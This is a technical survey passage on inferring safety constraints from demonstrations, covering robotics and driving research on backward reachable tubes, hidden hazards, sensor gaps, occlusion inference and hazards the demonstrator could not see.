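Even with every feature available, constraint inference may not recover the prohibition the demonstrator had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a driver who wants to avoid hitting a tree. The failure set consists of the states in which the car has already hit the tree. The backward reachable tube also includes every state from which the driver can no longer be sure of avoiding the tree, given the car's brakes and steering and the worst disturbance it might meet.

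For a car heading straight for a wall at speed *v*, with maximum braking *b* and no disturbance, the tube begins *v*²/(2*b*) from the wall. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. A car 15 metres from the wall at this speed hasn't failed yet, but it will hit the wall even under maximum braking.

The proof first shows that safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the two sets. A driver who never hits the tree must also stay out of the tube, because a crash would follow from there. Staying out of the tube also keeps the driver from hitting the tree, which lies inside it. The best policy is therefore the same whether the driver has to avoid the tree or the tube.

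The constraint learner then compares the demonstrator with a policy that has no constraints. It trains a classifier to tell apart the states that the two visit, and the best possible classifier gives each state the score

*c*(*s*) = log(ρ_free(*s*) / ρ_D(*s*)),

where ρ_free(*s*) and ρ_D(*s*) are how often the unconstrained policy and the demonstrator visit it. The score is infinite wherever the demonstrator never goes, and the learner marks those states as forbidden. The theorem assumes that both policies act randomly enough to reach every state open to them. The states that the demonstrator never visits are then exactly the tube. Few real demonstrators are that thorough, although combining demonstrations of many tasks covers more of the safe states.

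Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car and a round obstacle, using about 200 combinations of start and goal. One version of the car had roughly twice as much control over its speed and steering as the other. The constraint learned from the nimble car nearly matched the obstacle, while the one learned from the sluggish car was visibly larger. Both constraints resembled the tubes that the researchers had calculated directly. This difference had been hidden because studies of constraint learning commonly use nimble systems, for which the tube and the obstacle are almost the same.

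The inferred constraint thus depends on the demonstrator's brakes and steering. If the demonstrations came from a lorry that can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the constraint at 20 metres per second would begin 50 metres from the wall, and a car using it would stay back twice as far as necessary. A lorry using the car's 25-metre constraint can stay safe if it plans ahead with a correct model of its own brakes, because it will then start braking at 50 metres. If it only checks whether it is inside the forbidden region, it will brake too late.

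As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several machines with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. These states match the failure set more closely when the machines are more nimble.

### A learner that sees the hazard later

Qadri and colleagues consider differences in how machines move, not in what they can detect. But their argument can be extended to a learner that detects hazards later than the demonstrator, and the consequences look worse.

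Suppose a driver travelling at 20 metres per second can spot a fallen tree 100 metres ahead. The learner is a car with the same brakes, but its camera recognises a fallen tree only within 20 metres. Ignoring reaction time, the inferred constraint forbids being within 25 metres of a tree at that speed. The constraint is correct for the car too, but the car comes within 25 metres of the tree at full speed before its camera recognises the tree.

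What the car needs is a lower speed wherever a tree might be lying beyond the camera's range:

*v* ≤ √(2 × 8 × 20) = 17.9 metres per second, or about 64 km/h.

The driver safely exceeded this limit on every open stretch of road. Under the likelihood method, a constraint that any demonstration violates has a likelihood of zero, so the demonstrations count as conclusive evidence against the rule that would keep the learner safe. More demonstrations won't help unless the driver slows down to suit the camera.

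Engineers could work out the proper limit themselves from the camera's range, the car's brakes and the location of the danger. But they would need the failure set to locate the danger, and constraint learning does not separate that set from the states in which the demonstrator can no longer avoid failure.

### More tasks and better algorithms

A natural response to an unreliable inference is to collect more varied demonstrations, since many prohibitions apply whatever the task. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. In demonstrations of a single task, most of the actions the demonstrator didn't take were just of no use for that task, but fewer permitted actions go unused across many tasks.

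The test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with ten tasks that each combined a start and a goal. The algorithm inferred imaginary walls from the demonstrations of one task, and these would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and combining them didn't work either. When the algorithm used all the demonstrations together, it approximately recovered the real walls.

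Even then, Kim and colleagues can guarantee that they determine a constraint uniquely only under demanding conditions. They need as many independent demonstrator policies as there are state-action pairs, which would be 400 for a 10-by-10 grid with four moves. Each policy must also be one that would have earned more reward by breaking the constraint. A weaker guarantee holds on average over new tasks, if they come from the same source as the old ones. Both guarantees assume that the learner can represent the true constraint.

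*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives an example of how much uncertainty can remain when this assumption holds. A 5-by-5 grid has 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sets of forbidden squares. Four demonstrations around a U-shaped obstacle reduce these to 256 if the learner considers only which squares the demonstrator entered, and to 3 if it also works out which shorter paths the demonstrator must have had a reason to reject. No further demonstration can distinguish those three, because no task has a shorter path that runs through just one of the two doubtful squares.

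Chou and colleagues also prove that safe demonstrations can establish only the outer layer of a forbidden region. If the demonstrator moves at most a distance Δ per step, the learner cannot be certain about anything deeper than Δ, because any path to the interior passes through the outer layer first. This does no harm to a learner that takes equally short steps, but one that takes longer steps could land beyond that layer.

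When the robot can't perceive a relevant feature, extra tasks can rule out false explanations but can't supply the true one. If the porter makes a delivery along another corridor that is bright and dry, the robot can immediately discard the rule "avoid bright floor". It then forbids the two wet corridors by position, which is a better rule as long as the leak stays where it is. If the wet patch moves every day, there is no false rule to discard, and the robot would learn no more about what to avoid from a hundred tasks than from one.

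Better algorithms have the same limit. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) trains a model of how the robot moves and uses it to simulate small variations on the demonstrator's actions. If a variation would have earned more reward, the method takes this as evidence that the variation is prohibited, since an optimal demonstrator would otherwise have chosen it. On five simulated robot tasks, it produced 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than an earlier method that also needed recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. For one four-legged robot, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps per 1,000-step episode.

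However, the learned constraint still depends only on the recorded state and action. If the porter's shortest route is sometimes wet, the simulated short cut looks forbidden on wet days, while the real trips show that it is permitted on dry days. Without a feature for water, the algorithm gets contradictory examples of the same corridor.

### A guarantee that covers only the listed features

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, a method that guarantees the learner will be as safe as the rules require, even when the rules and the demonstrators' goals are unknown. This is a stronger result than inferring a likely constraint.

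It assumes that every safety rule sets a limit on some total cost, and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features. If *f*(π) is the list of feature totals for policy π, the cost is *k* · *f*(π) for some unknown weights *k*. Let the demonstrators' policies π₁ to π_*n* all respect the limit, and let the learner find a policy whose totals are a blend of theirs,

*f*(π) = λ₁*f*(π₁) + … + λ_*n* *f*(π_*n*),

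where no λ is negative and they add up to 1. The learner's cost is then the same blend of the demonstrators' costs, so it cannot exceed the limit. For example, if one safe driver spends 10% of the time close to other cars and another spends 20%, a policy that spends 15% must be safe too, provided that its other features are the same blend of the two drivers'.

This guarantee can fail when a feature is missing, as the delivery robot shows. When the wet patch moves at random, the porter uses each route on a quarter of the trips and never steps in water. A robot that picks routes at random has the same observable totals, so CoCoRL would certify it as safe, yet it meets the wet patch on 25% of its runs. The guarantee's assumption fails here because the cost of stepping in water is not a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each route. If the same corridor were always wet, the cost would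 be such a sum, and the guarantee would hold even if the robot had never detected any water.

With suitable features, the method performed as the theory predicts. Lindner and colleagues tested it on a simulated road junction, where the car learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. In another test, it learned among cautious drivers and then met aggressive ones. The car remained safe in both tests, and with about 200 demonstrations it earned a high reward. Sometimes the software could not find a policy within the safe set, so the car defaulted to standing still before the junction. The features included direct indicators for crashing and for leaving the road, so the learner had all the features that mattered. The paper lists the need for suitable features among the method's main limitations.

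The same experiments compared inferred constraints with inferred rewards. Cars that learned by inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and followed other vehicles too closely, especially on a new task. This is probably because the inferred penalty was the wrong size for the new reward, as in the earlier example of a state that might be a cliff or a puddle. Another obstacle is theoretical, because the best policy under a limit on total cost may have to choose at random between actions, whereas an ordinary reward function always has a best policy that doesn't. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some environments, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could infer has an unsafe optimal policy.

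CoCoRL stays safe by restricting the learner to blends of earlier behaviour. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner cannot generalise meaningfully and may do extremely badly on a new task. Their own method can permit behaviour that nobody demonstrated, but it requires the reward for each task and a reasonable set of candidate constraints.

### Stating the rule

If people know the rule, they can state it instead of leaving the learner to infer it. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) gives the learner demonstrations and a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid this" or "do this before that". The algorithm looks for a reward and a policy that reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour and also satisfy the rule with at least a given probability.

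One test is a maze of 14 cells. The demonstrator knows exactly which cell it is in, but in most cells the learner can observe only whether there are walls next to it, so six of the corridor cells look identical. Two cells are traps, and the rule requires the learner to avoid them with a probability of at least 90%.

Without the rule, a learner with no memory earned 57% less when its demonstrator knew the exact cell than when the demonstrator had only partial observations like its own. With memory, the loss was 18%, because a record of recent observations helps distinguish cells that look alike. When the learner also had the rule, the demonstrator's extra knowledge made almost no difference.

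The rule helped this much because the learner's model of the maze already included all 14 cells, the probable result of each move, and a label on the two traps. Although the learner was unsure of its own position, its model included the traps' locations, so it could calculate how likely any policy was to end in a trap. The rule "avoid wet floor" would help the delivery robot far less, because the robot's model has no label for wet floor and the robot cannot detect it.

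A rule can still be useful to a robot that has only a rough idea of the danger. If engineers tell the delivery robot that one of the four routes is wet each day, it can work out that any choice has a 75% chance of being dry. It cannot satisfy a rule that demands 90%, and discovering this before setting out would be a good reason to stop and ask. However, the algorithm of Djeumou and colleagues would still return a policy, because it ensures there is always a solution by treating the required probability as a target and subtracting a penalty for any shortfall. Someone would have to check the size of the shortfall before letting the robot go.

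## Detecting hazards missing from the learner's features

The delivery robot could work out that no route was safe enough only because engineers had told it about the wet patch. A learner with no feature for a hazard cannot find it by studying its own observations more closely, so it needs evidence from elsewhere. A person may object to something the learner does, a better sensor may detect the danger during development, or another driver who can see the hazard may brake for it.

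### One bad label and many good ones

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that learns to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, nothing in its features separates an ambulance from other traffic, so it drives on when it should pull over. To define such a blind spot, let *A*(*s*, *a*) be 1 if action *a* is unacceptable in the real state *s*, and 0 otherwise. The observation *o* is a blind spot if

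*A*(*s*, π(*o*)) = 1 for at least one real state *s* with *f*_L(*s*) = *o*.

The definition of a blind spot depends on the policy as well as the sensors. A car that drove slowly everywhere would have fewer blind spots than a fast one with the same cameras.

Suppose a person who can see the ambulance watches the car and labels its actions. A single "unacceptable" label proves that the observation is a blind spot, since the definition requires only one bad case. An "acceptable" label shows only that the action was fine in that real situation, and other situations may produce the same observation. If 1% of the situations that produce it contain an ambulance, there is a 37% chance that 100 randomly chosen cases will all be labeled acceptable. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 299 acceptable labels, or almost 30,000 if the ambulance is there one time in 10,000.

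A second difficulty is that demonstrations show what the demonstrator did, but not whether the learner's own choice would have been acceptable. If the demonstrator brakes where the learner would have coasted, the learner may have missed a danger, or both actions may be fine.

### Demonstrations and corrections

Ramakrishnan's team compared ways of collecting labels in two simple video games. In Catcher, the learner had trained to move a paddle under falling fruit. In the altered version, some of the fruit on the right was bad, and standing directly beneath it lost the learner 100 points. The learner's features included the positions of the fruit and the paddle but not the type of fruit. In FlappyBird, the learner had trained to fly high between pipes. Flying high became dangerous near low copper pipes, but the learner could not tell copper from steel.

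A program that could see the missing feature played the part of the human. It either demonstrated the game or watched the learner play and interrupted unacceptable actions. In one version of the demonstrations, the learner treated every difference between its own choice and the demonstrator's as a possible blind spot. In another, the demonstrator reviewed these differences afterwards and marked which of the learner's choices were unacceptable.

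An algorithm then estimated how reliable the labels were and combined the labels for each observation. A classifier trained on the results predicted blind spots among unlabeled observations. Because blind spots were rare, the researchers repeated the known ones in the training data, then adjusted the classifier's threshold so that it would not flag too many observations. In use, the learner asked for help whenever it came to a predicted blind spot.

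The table gives the results with a lenient demonstrator, who objected only to the more harmful actions. The F1 score is 1 if the classifier finds every blind spot and raises no false alarms.

| Source of labels | Catcher: F1 on new observations | FlappyBird: reward | FlappyBird: how often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (never asks) | – | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, all differences counted | 0.274 | −186 | 23% |
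| Demonstrations, differences reviewed | 0.152 | −373 | 5% |
| Corrections | 0.520 | −125 | 14% |
| None (always asks) | – | 13 | 100% |

Corrections were more informative than demonstrations because they came from the situations where the learner got into trouble. In Catcher, the demonstrator moved away from bad fruit early, so the demonstrations showed almost nothing about what to do near it, but the learner went straight toward it when acting on its own.

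Reviewing the demonstrations removed false alarms but made the outcome worse. Moving towards a bad fruit is still acceptable from far away, so the review cleared the observations made there. The learner then approached without asking and reached a region that no demonstration had covered. When the learner treated every difference as suspicious, some of the false alarms acted as a safety margin because they made it ask early, and the demonstrator steered it away.

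With a strict demonstrator, who accepted only the best action, the three sources of labels gave similar F1 scores in Catcher, between 0.45 and 0.48 on new observations. Labels for randomly chosen situations gave 0.99, which suggests that the other scores were low mostly because of which situations the labels covered. People don't supervise a car at random moments of unrelated journeys, so 0.99 is best treated as an upper bound on what to expect in practice.

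Even the best learner in the table did far worse than one that always asked. Ramakrishnan and colleagues set the threshold to treat a missed blind spot and a needless question as equally bad. They suggest lowering the threshold where mistakes do more harm. Corrections also have a drawback that the games do not show, since the learner has to come close to the hazard while a person watches and intervenes in time.

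### When nothing visible accompanies the hazard

The classifier can generalise only if blind spots correlate with something the learner observes, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues explicitly assume that they do. A car with no feature for emergency vehicles may still register size and colour, and ambulances tend to be large and brightly painted. In Catcher, bad fruit fell only on the right, so horizontal position was a clue.

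Without such a clue, the learner can fail in two ways. With few labels, the bad ones will be scattered among observations that otherwise look safe, and the classifier will find no pattern in them. With many labels, every observation that might conceal the hazard will eventually get a bad one. The learner then correctly identifies all of these observations as blind spots and has to ask every time, as the delivery robot would at each of its four corridors.

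A clue can also stop working, as when a classifier that recognises ambulances by their size misses a paramedic on a motorcycle. This is the same weakness as in causal confusion, but a clue that falsely indicates a hazard does less damage here, because the learner asks an unnecessary question instead of taking a wrong action.

### Wax that overheats out of sight

Engineers can also look for a missing feature by fitting a second sensor during development. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) did this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax on a hotplate, where the wax had to stay below 72°C. One version of the robot had only a colour camera, and the other also had a thermal camera.

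Both versions use a world model, a learned simulation of the robot's surroundings. One network compresses each image into a list of numbers, and another predicts how those numbers will change with each action. A classifier learns which lists correspond to overheating. A safety filter lets the robot's ordinary policy act until the filter predicts a failure, then a fallback policy takes over. The fallback policy learns entirely inside the world model, so it can learn to avoid only hazards that the model represents.

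The ordinary policy in this test left the pan on the hotplate. The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. The filter with only the colour camera failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

The thermal camera supplied the labels for both versions, so the colour-only model learned from correct labels of when the wax was too hot. But it could not reliably connect those labels with anything in its images, because they showed melted wax but not its temperature. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the robot can't tell from its observations whether it is violating the safety rule at that moment.

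In a simulated version, a vehicle started inside a hot area and had to leave before it overheated. The colour images showed burn damage only after the vehicle had left. The filter learned to accelerate out when it had thermal images, but with colour images alone it learned to stop and stay inside, where the vehicle overheated without the images ever showing damage.

### Measuring what a sensor reveals

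Kim and colleagues propose a test that engineers can run before they let a robot act. It estimates the mutual information between an observation *X* and the safety label *Y*,

*I*(*Y*; *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and *H*(*Y* | *X*) the uncertainty that remains after the observation. Dividing by *H*(*Y*) puts the result on a scale from 0, for an observation that says nothing about safety, to 1, for one that settles the question.

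The engineers estimate the remaining uncertainty by training a simple classifier to predict the label from the encoded image and measuring how much probability it gives to the correct labels on new data. For the wax, the colour camera scored 0.221, the thermal camera 0.801, and the two together 0.853.

The cameras differ much less in ordinary accuracy, which is 87% for colour and 97% for thermal. Accuracy can be misleading when danger is rare, as it was for the clone that never braked.

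The estimate is a lower bound, because a better classifier might extract more from the same images. A low score can therefore mean that the sensor doesn't register the hazard or that the network has discarded the relevant detail. More importantly, the test needs correct safety labels, so somebody must already have thought of overheating and found a way to measure it. The test can't reveal that a camera misses a danger nobody has considered.

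### A bottle that may or may not be full

Some failures are easy to detect once they happen but hard to predict. In Kim and colleagues' second task, the robot arm tilted an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, over a plate. More than five spilled grains counted as a failure. A colour camera scored 0.962 on the mutual-information test because it could easily detect rice on the plate, but it could not show whether the bottle contained any. The researchers call this a prediction gap, and a touch sensor on the robot's finger helped to close it.

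In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill risk below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused spills. The model with touch made that mistake once.

Detecting a prediction gap requires a different test. The model receives three moments of recorded data, predicts the next stretch without any further images, and classifies each predicted moment as safe or unsafe. The engineers then compare those answers with what happened. On the rice task, the overall scores were almost identical, with an F1 of 0.988 for the model using colour alone and 0.991 for the model that also used touch. When the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time. This gap barely shows in the overall scores because most moments are easy to classify.

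### Caution in place of information

Fitting the missing sensor to every robot may be too expensive. For the wax, Kim and colleagues tried using the thermal camera only in training. They trained a new model to reconstruct both the colour and the thermal images from the colour images alone. The robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the colour camera.

It scored 0.15 on the mutual-information test, no better than before, so it had not learned to detect heat. But it had become better at predicting the effects of its actions, in particular that lifting the pan reduces the danger. The original colour-only filter often intervened before the wax overheated, but its fallback policy then left the pan where it was.

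The new filter still could not determine when to lift, so it acted early. On the thermal camera's brightness scale, where 0.75 marked overheating, it intervened at 0.52 on average, compared with 0.70 for the filter that had thermal images during deployment. Its timing also varied about three times as much. It would keep the wax from burning, but would often lift before the wax had melted.

For the rice, the researchers kept the same model and changed the predicted risk at which the robot refuses to pour. They recorded 50 spills, noted the highest risk the model had predicted for each movement that caused one, and set the limit at the sixth-lowest of these values. If future spills resemble the recorded ones, a new spill is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. Its predicted risk falls below the limit only if it takes one of the lowest six places, which has a probability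 of 6/51, or just under 12%. This procedure is a form of conformal prediction, and its guarantee holds however inaccurate the model's probabilities are.

The poor model needs a much stricter limit to meet the guarantee. The colour-only robot had to refuse any movement with a predicted risk of 2% or more, while the robot with touch could go up to 24%. Each robot then made 50 attempts with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

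| Sensors in use | Poured when the bottle was full | Poured when the bottle was empty |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both robots spilled about as rarely as intended. The colour-only robot did so by refusing to pour most of the time, almost as often when the bottle was empty as when it was full. Touch let the robot make many more harmless pours but did not reduce spills.

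The guarantee covers only spills like those in the calibration data. A different grain, a heavier bottle or a faster pour would require new recordings. Collecting them means deliberately causing 50 failures, which is easy when a failure is spilled rice but unacceptable when it could injure a pedestrian.

### Other drivers as sensors

On a road, people who can see a hidden hazard are often in plain view. Suppose a car in the next lane blocks a self-driving car's view of a crossing. The driver of that car can see whether anyone is there, and brakes or doesn't. Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, treat this driver as an additional instrument whose reading is the driver's behaviour. With *m* for what occupies the hidden area and *a* for what the driver does, Bayes' rule gives

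P(*m* | *a*) = P(*a* | *m*) P(*m*) / P(*a*).

The formula should include the term P(*a* | *m*) here, because the other driver acted on information that the learner lacks. Including it misled the learner on the icy road, where the action was the learner's own.

For example, suppose a pedestrian is behind the other car in 2% of approaches, and drivers slow down in 90% of approaches with a pedestrian and 5% of those without one. If the driver slows down, the probability of a pedestrian rises from 2% to 27%. If the driver carries on, it falls to 0.2%. How far it falls depends heavily on the driver's attention. If drivers slowed down for only half of pedestrians, carrying on would lower the probability only to 1.1%.

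To learn how drivers react, Afolabi and colleagues had five people drive towards a crossing in a simulator, for 1,440 approaches in all, half of them with a pedestrian. Their program sorted the driving into ten typical patterns of speed and braking, and counted how often each pattern occurred with each arrangement of the space ahead. It then used the driver's behaviour to fill in the hidden part of another car's map. The average error fell from 1.085 to 0.169, where 0 means a perfect match with the true map.

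The task was harder in real traffic. The researchers took video clips recorded from cars near pedestrians and tested where the method would place the pedestrian for a second car that could not see them. The table shows the probability the method assigned to the pedestrian's true position.

| What the visible driver was doing | Probability at the true position |
|---|---|
| Ignored (all hidden positions equally likely) | 0.064 |
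| Standing still | 0.257 |
| Slowing down | 0.080 |
| Speeding up | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
| Moving fast | 0.002 |

A stationary car quadrupled the estimated probability of a pedestrian, which is the most useful case for safety. But a fast-moving car cut it to about a thirtieth, even though these clips did contain a pedestrian. Afolabi and colleagues note that steady driving was rare in the data and is not very informative without more context. A safer design might let other drivers' behaviour raise the estimated risk freely but lower it only slightly.

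### Several witnesses

Steady driving is ambiguous because a driver can hold a steady speed on an open road or in moving traffic. A single averaged map would show the space ahead as half full, which is wrong in both cases. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains a network to produce several possible maps from one second of driving, each with its own probability. The most likely maps show something ahead when the driver slows down, while an open road and a line of traffic are about equally likely when the driver's speed is constant.

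The method then combines the evidence from all visible drivers, using a rule that distinguishes conflicting evidence from no evidence. If one driver's behaviour suggests a 70% chance that a spot is occupied, the method estimates 69%, because it assigns 5% of the belief to uncertainty. A second driver whose behaviour suggests the same chance raises the estimate to 82%.

This calculation treats each driver's behavior as independent evidence. In one of the paper's scenes, four drivers stopped because a hidden car was passing, and the method correctly marked the hidden area as occupied. If three of them had stopped only because the first one did, the calculation would have counted one piece of evidence four times.

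Itkina and colleagues tested the method on recordings from a busy intersection without traffic lights. It classified 72.2% of the hidden map squares correctly, compared with 68.2% for the older method from Afolabi's team. For squares that contained something, the new method classified 66.0% correctly and the older one 83.4%. Nearly all hidden squares were empty, so the overall score mostly reflects success at recognising empty road. The older method might be better when detecting a hidden vehicle matters more than recognising empty squares.

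The same idea can help a robot among pedestrians, who also slow down or step aside for people the robot can't see. *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (Mun, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) trained one network on a complete map of a simulated crowd. A second network learned to produce the same internal summary from only the robot's last second of observations. The robot then learned to navigate from that second summary, and it avoided collisions about as well as a robot that could see everyone. Rewarding the network for drawing an accurate map of the hidden people made navigation worse, so the researchers left that reward out. The simulated pedestrians reliably made room for one another, which real pedestrians sometimes fail to do.

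### How well recent systems do

Finding hidden road users remained difficult in 2026. *Don't double it* (Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues, 2026) re-examined SceneInformer, a leading earlier model that estimates whether each point in a hidden area is occupied. At the settings that gave its good published results, fewer than 2% of the points it marked as occupied really were, partly because it often marked many points around a single car. Its training had counted a missed road user 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, which favored marking too many points.

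The new model pairs each real road user with one prediction. The paper compares it with SceneInformer using a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, and allows position errors of up to two metres. With the most hidden road users, the new model scored 0.28 and SceneInformer 0.18. A version of the new model that did not also have to predict movements scored 0.31. Many of the hidden vehicles had been in view moments earlier, and a model can find those by extending their last known movement. Cars that had never been in view were harder to find. In one of the two scenes the paper shows, both models missed such a car completely.

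Vision-language models, which can describe a scene in words, offer another approach. *What's Hidden Matters* (Chahe, Naes and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,250 short driving scenes, selected because knowing about a hidden road user would greatly change a car's planned path. The models had to identify, among other things, the hidden object, what was hiding it, its direction and the clue that revealed it, such as another vehicle's reaction. On average, the best model not trained for the task got 44.0% of these answers right, and the best model trained for it got 59.4%. These figures need some care because GPT-5 wrote most of the reference answers, with the hidden object marked for it, and "hidden" included objects that were up to 40% visible. Every scene also contained a hidden road user, so the test does not measure how often the models would raise a false alarm when nothing is hidden.

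A model can raise fewer false alarms and still be worse at detecting real hazards. In one example from *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025), a model trained to look for early signs of danger treated the brake lights of the car ahead as a hint of a hidden obstacle and recommended slowing down, while the original model kept its speed. But around crossings and intersections with blind areas, the trained model reported fewer imaginary hazards and was also worse at identifying the real hazard.

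Engineers can also write the inference down as a rule. *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system with a library of formal risk rules. One rule is that unexplained braking may mean something unseen is crossing. The system applies a rule only when the current scene meets all of its conditions. It scored 2.76 points higher on collision avoidance than a system that looked up relevant rules and let a language model decide whether they applied. That gain comes from the whole library, and the paper illustrates the hidden-pedestrian case with a single example.

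Once a car suspects a hidden hazard, it must still decide how much to slow down. Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* that assuming the worst about every hidden area is safe but can bring traffic to a standstill, while predictions of exactly where a hidden vehicle will go are unreliable. Their planner instead estimates a risk *R* for each stretch of road and adds a penalty of *R* × *v*² for driving through it at speed *v*. Halving the speed cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the car slows beside parked vans without stopping at every one. Filtering the teacher's inputs in LEAD could not produce this precaution by itself. Ordinary recordings contain few encounters with hidden vehicles, so Jia and colleagues trained the risk estimates on artificial ones, in which a simulated vehicle emerges from the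 hidden area and heads for the car's path.

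## Hazards the demonstrator could not see

*Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) describes other agents' decisions as evidence about things hidden from a system, such as when a driver brakes for a pedestrian the system can't see. But those decisions carry no information about things the agents themselves don't observe. The person in the earlier example who reached across the hot pipe would have reached across a cold one just as readily. If a robot with a thermal camera takes that reach as proof that the pipe is safe, it will ignore a warning from its own sensor.

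### How much one pass proves

Suppose 10% of the pipes in a factory are hot enough to burn. The demonstrator notices a hot pipe with probability *n*, avoids every one he or she notices, and reaches across all the others. By Bayes' rule,

P(hot | reached across) = 0.1(1 − *n*) / [0.1(1 − *n*) + 0.9].

One pass lowers the chance that the pipe is hot from 10% to 0 if the demonstrator always notices heat, and to about 5% if the demonstrator notices it half the time. If the demonstrator never notices heat, the chance stays at 10%. Constraint inference in effect assumes that the demonstrator always notices the hazard.

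The value of further passes depends on why the demonstrator misses hazards. A distracted person may miss a hot pipe on one pass and notice it on the next, so each pass gives the robot new evidence, but a person in thick gloves misses it every time. Suppose the robot can't tell how thick the gloves are, and thinks it equally likely that the demonstrator always feels the heat or never does. The first pass is then as strong evidence as one by a distracted person who notices the pipe half the time, but later passes add nothing.

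| Passes | Distracted: notices half the time, independently | Gloves: always notices or never does | Never notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 5.3% | 10% |

After ten passes, a robot that mistook the effect of the gloves for distraction would underestimate the risk almost 500-fold. Ten demonstrators would be no better than one if they all wore the same kind of gloves.

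The assumption about *n* also determines how much weight the robot gives its own sensor. Suppose the thermal camera is 20 times as likely to give a warning for a hot pipe as for a cold one. The warning alone raises the odds that the pipe is hot from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%. If a demonstrator who notices half of all hot pipes has just reached across, the probability falls to 53%, still high enough for the robot to keep away. If the robot assumes that demonstrators notice every hot pipe, the probability is zero, however strong the warning.

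Passing through unharmed is separate evidence of safety, because a hazard that nobody noticed might still have hurt someone. Let *h* be the probability that an unnoticed hazard causes visible harm on one pass. The factor 1 − *n* in the formula then becomes (1 − *n*)(1 − *h*). For a demonstrator who never notices heat, one unharmed pass lowers the 10% risk to 5.3% if *h* is one half, but only to 9.9% if *h* is 1%. With *h* at 1%, a hundred unharmed passes would still leave a risk of 3.9%. Harm that takes years to appear, as with asbestos dust, does not show up in the recordings.

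The engineers lose this evidence if they discard every demonstration that ended in an injury, because the remaining recordings would show unharmed people whether or not the pipes were hot. The evidence also has to apply to the learner's body, since a floor that holds a 70 kg porter may give way under a 300 kg robot.

### Walls beyond the line of sight

For a solid wall, *h* is 1. Nobody can walk through one, so even a blindfolded person's route is free of walls. The places the person avoided are harder to interpret, because there may be a wall there or the person may never have seen the way through. *Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this case. Earlier methods assumed that the demonstrator knew the whole map and took the best route, so they could not account for someone who walks into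 a dead end and turns back.

In their model, the demonstrator can see in every direction but not through walls, and remembers everything seen so far. The demonstrator repeatedly plans the shortest route to the goal that avoids the known walls and follows it for a short distance before replanning. Knuth and colleagues proved that such a demonstrator changes plan only at the end or corner of a wall. The route consists of straight lines between these points, so the algorithm can check a proposed map using only the decisions made there. A map is consistent with the demonstration if, at each of these points, no route that began differently would have looked shorter given what the demonstrator knew at the time.

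To test a new path for the robot, the algorithm assumes that the path is free and searches for a consistent map. If it finds one, the path is "possibly safe". If it can prove that none exists, the path is "certainly unsafe".

The proof compares route lengths. Suppose the demonstrator left some corner on a route that must be at least 12 metres long. Suppose also that if the robot's new path were free, a route of at most 11 metres would be open from that corner, whatever walls filled the remaining space. The demonstrator knew of only some of those walls, so would then have taken the shorter route. Since the demonstrator took the longer one, the new path must be blocked.

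In one experiment, the robot had to plan a path through a simulated house from a single demonstration, with no map. The researchers generated 100 candidate paths and repeated the test 50 times. On average the algorithm classified 64 paths as certainly unsafe and 14 as possibly safe, and left 22 undecided because its practical version doesn't search every possible map. Only about five of the 14 possibly safe paths were safe in the real layout. Knuth and colleagues suggest that the robot could follow a possibly safe path and turn back if it finds the way blocked. That is reasonable for a wall, which the robot can stop in front of, but not for a hazard the robot can detect only after it has caused harm.

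A second experiment reconstructed a map from two successive trips by a scouting robot. The search took ten hours. The sampled maps helped a planner find routes that avoided the real walls, and the planner succeeded more often with more samples.

The method works in two dimensions with fixed walls made of straight segments. It assumes that every wall touches a corner of the demonstrator's route, which excludes free-standing obstacles. It also assumes that the demonstrator plans perfectly, which Knuth and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive for people. The "certainly unsafe" verdict is proven only under these assumptions. Extending the method to hot pipes would require replacing line of sight with a model of where the demonstrator could have felt heat.

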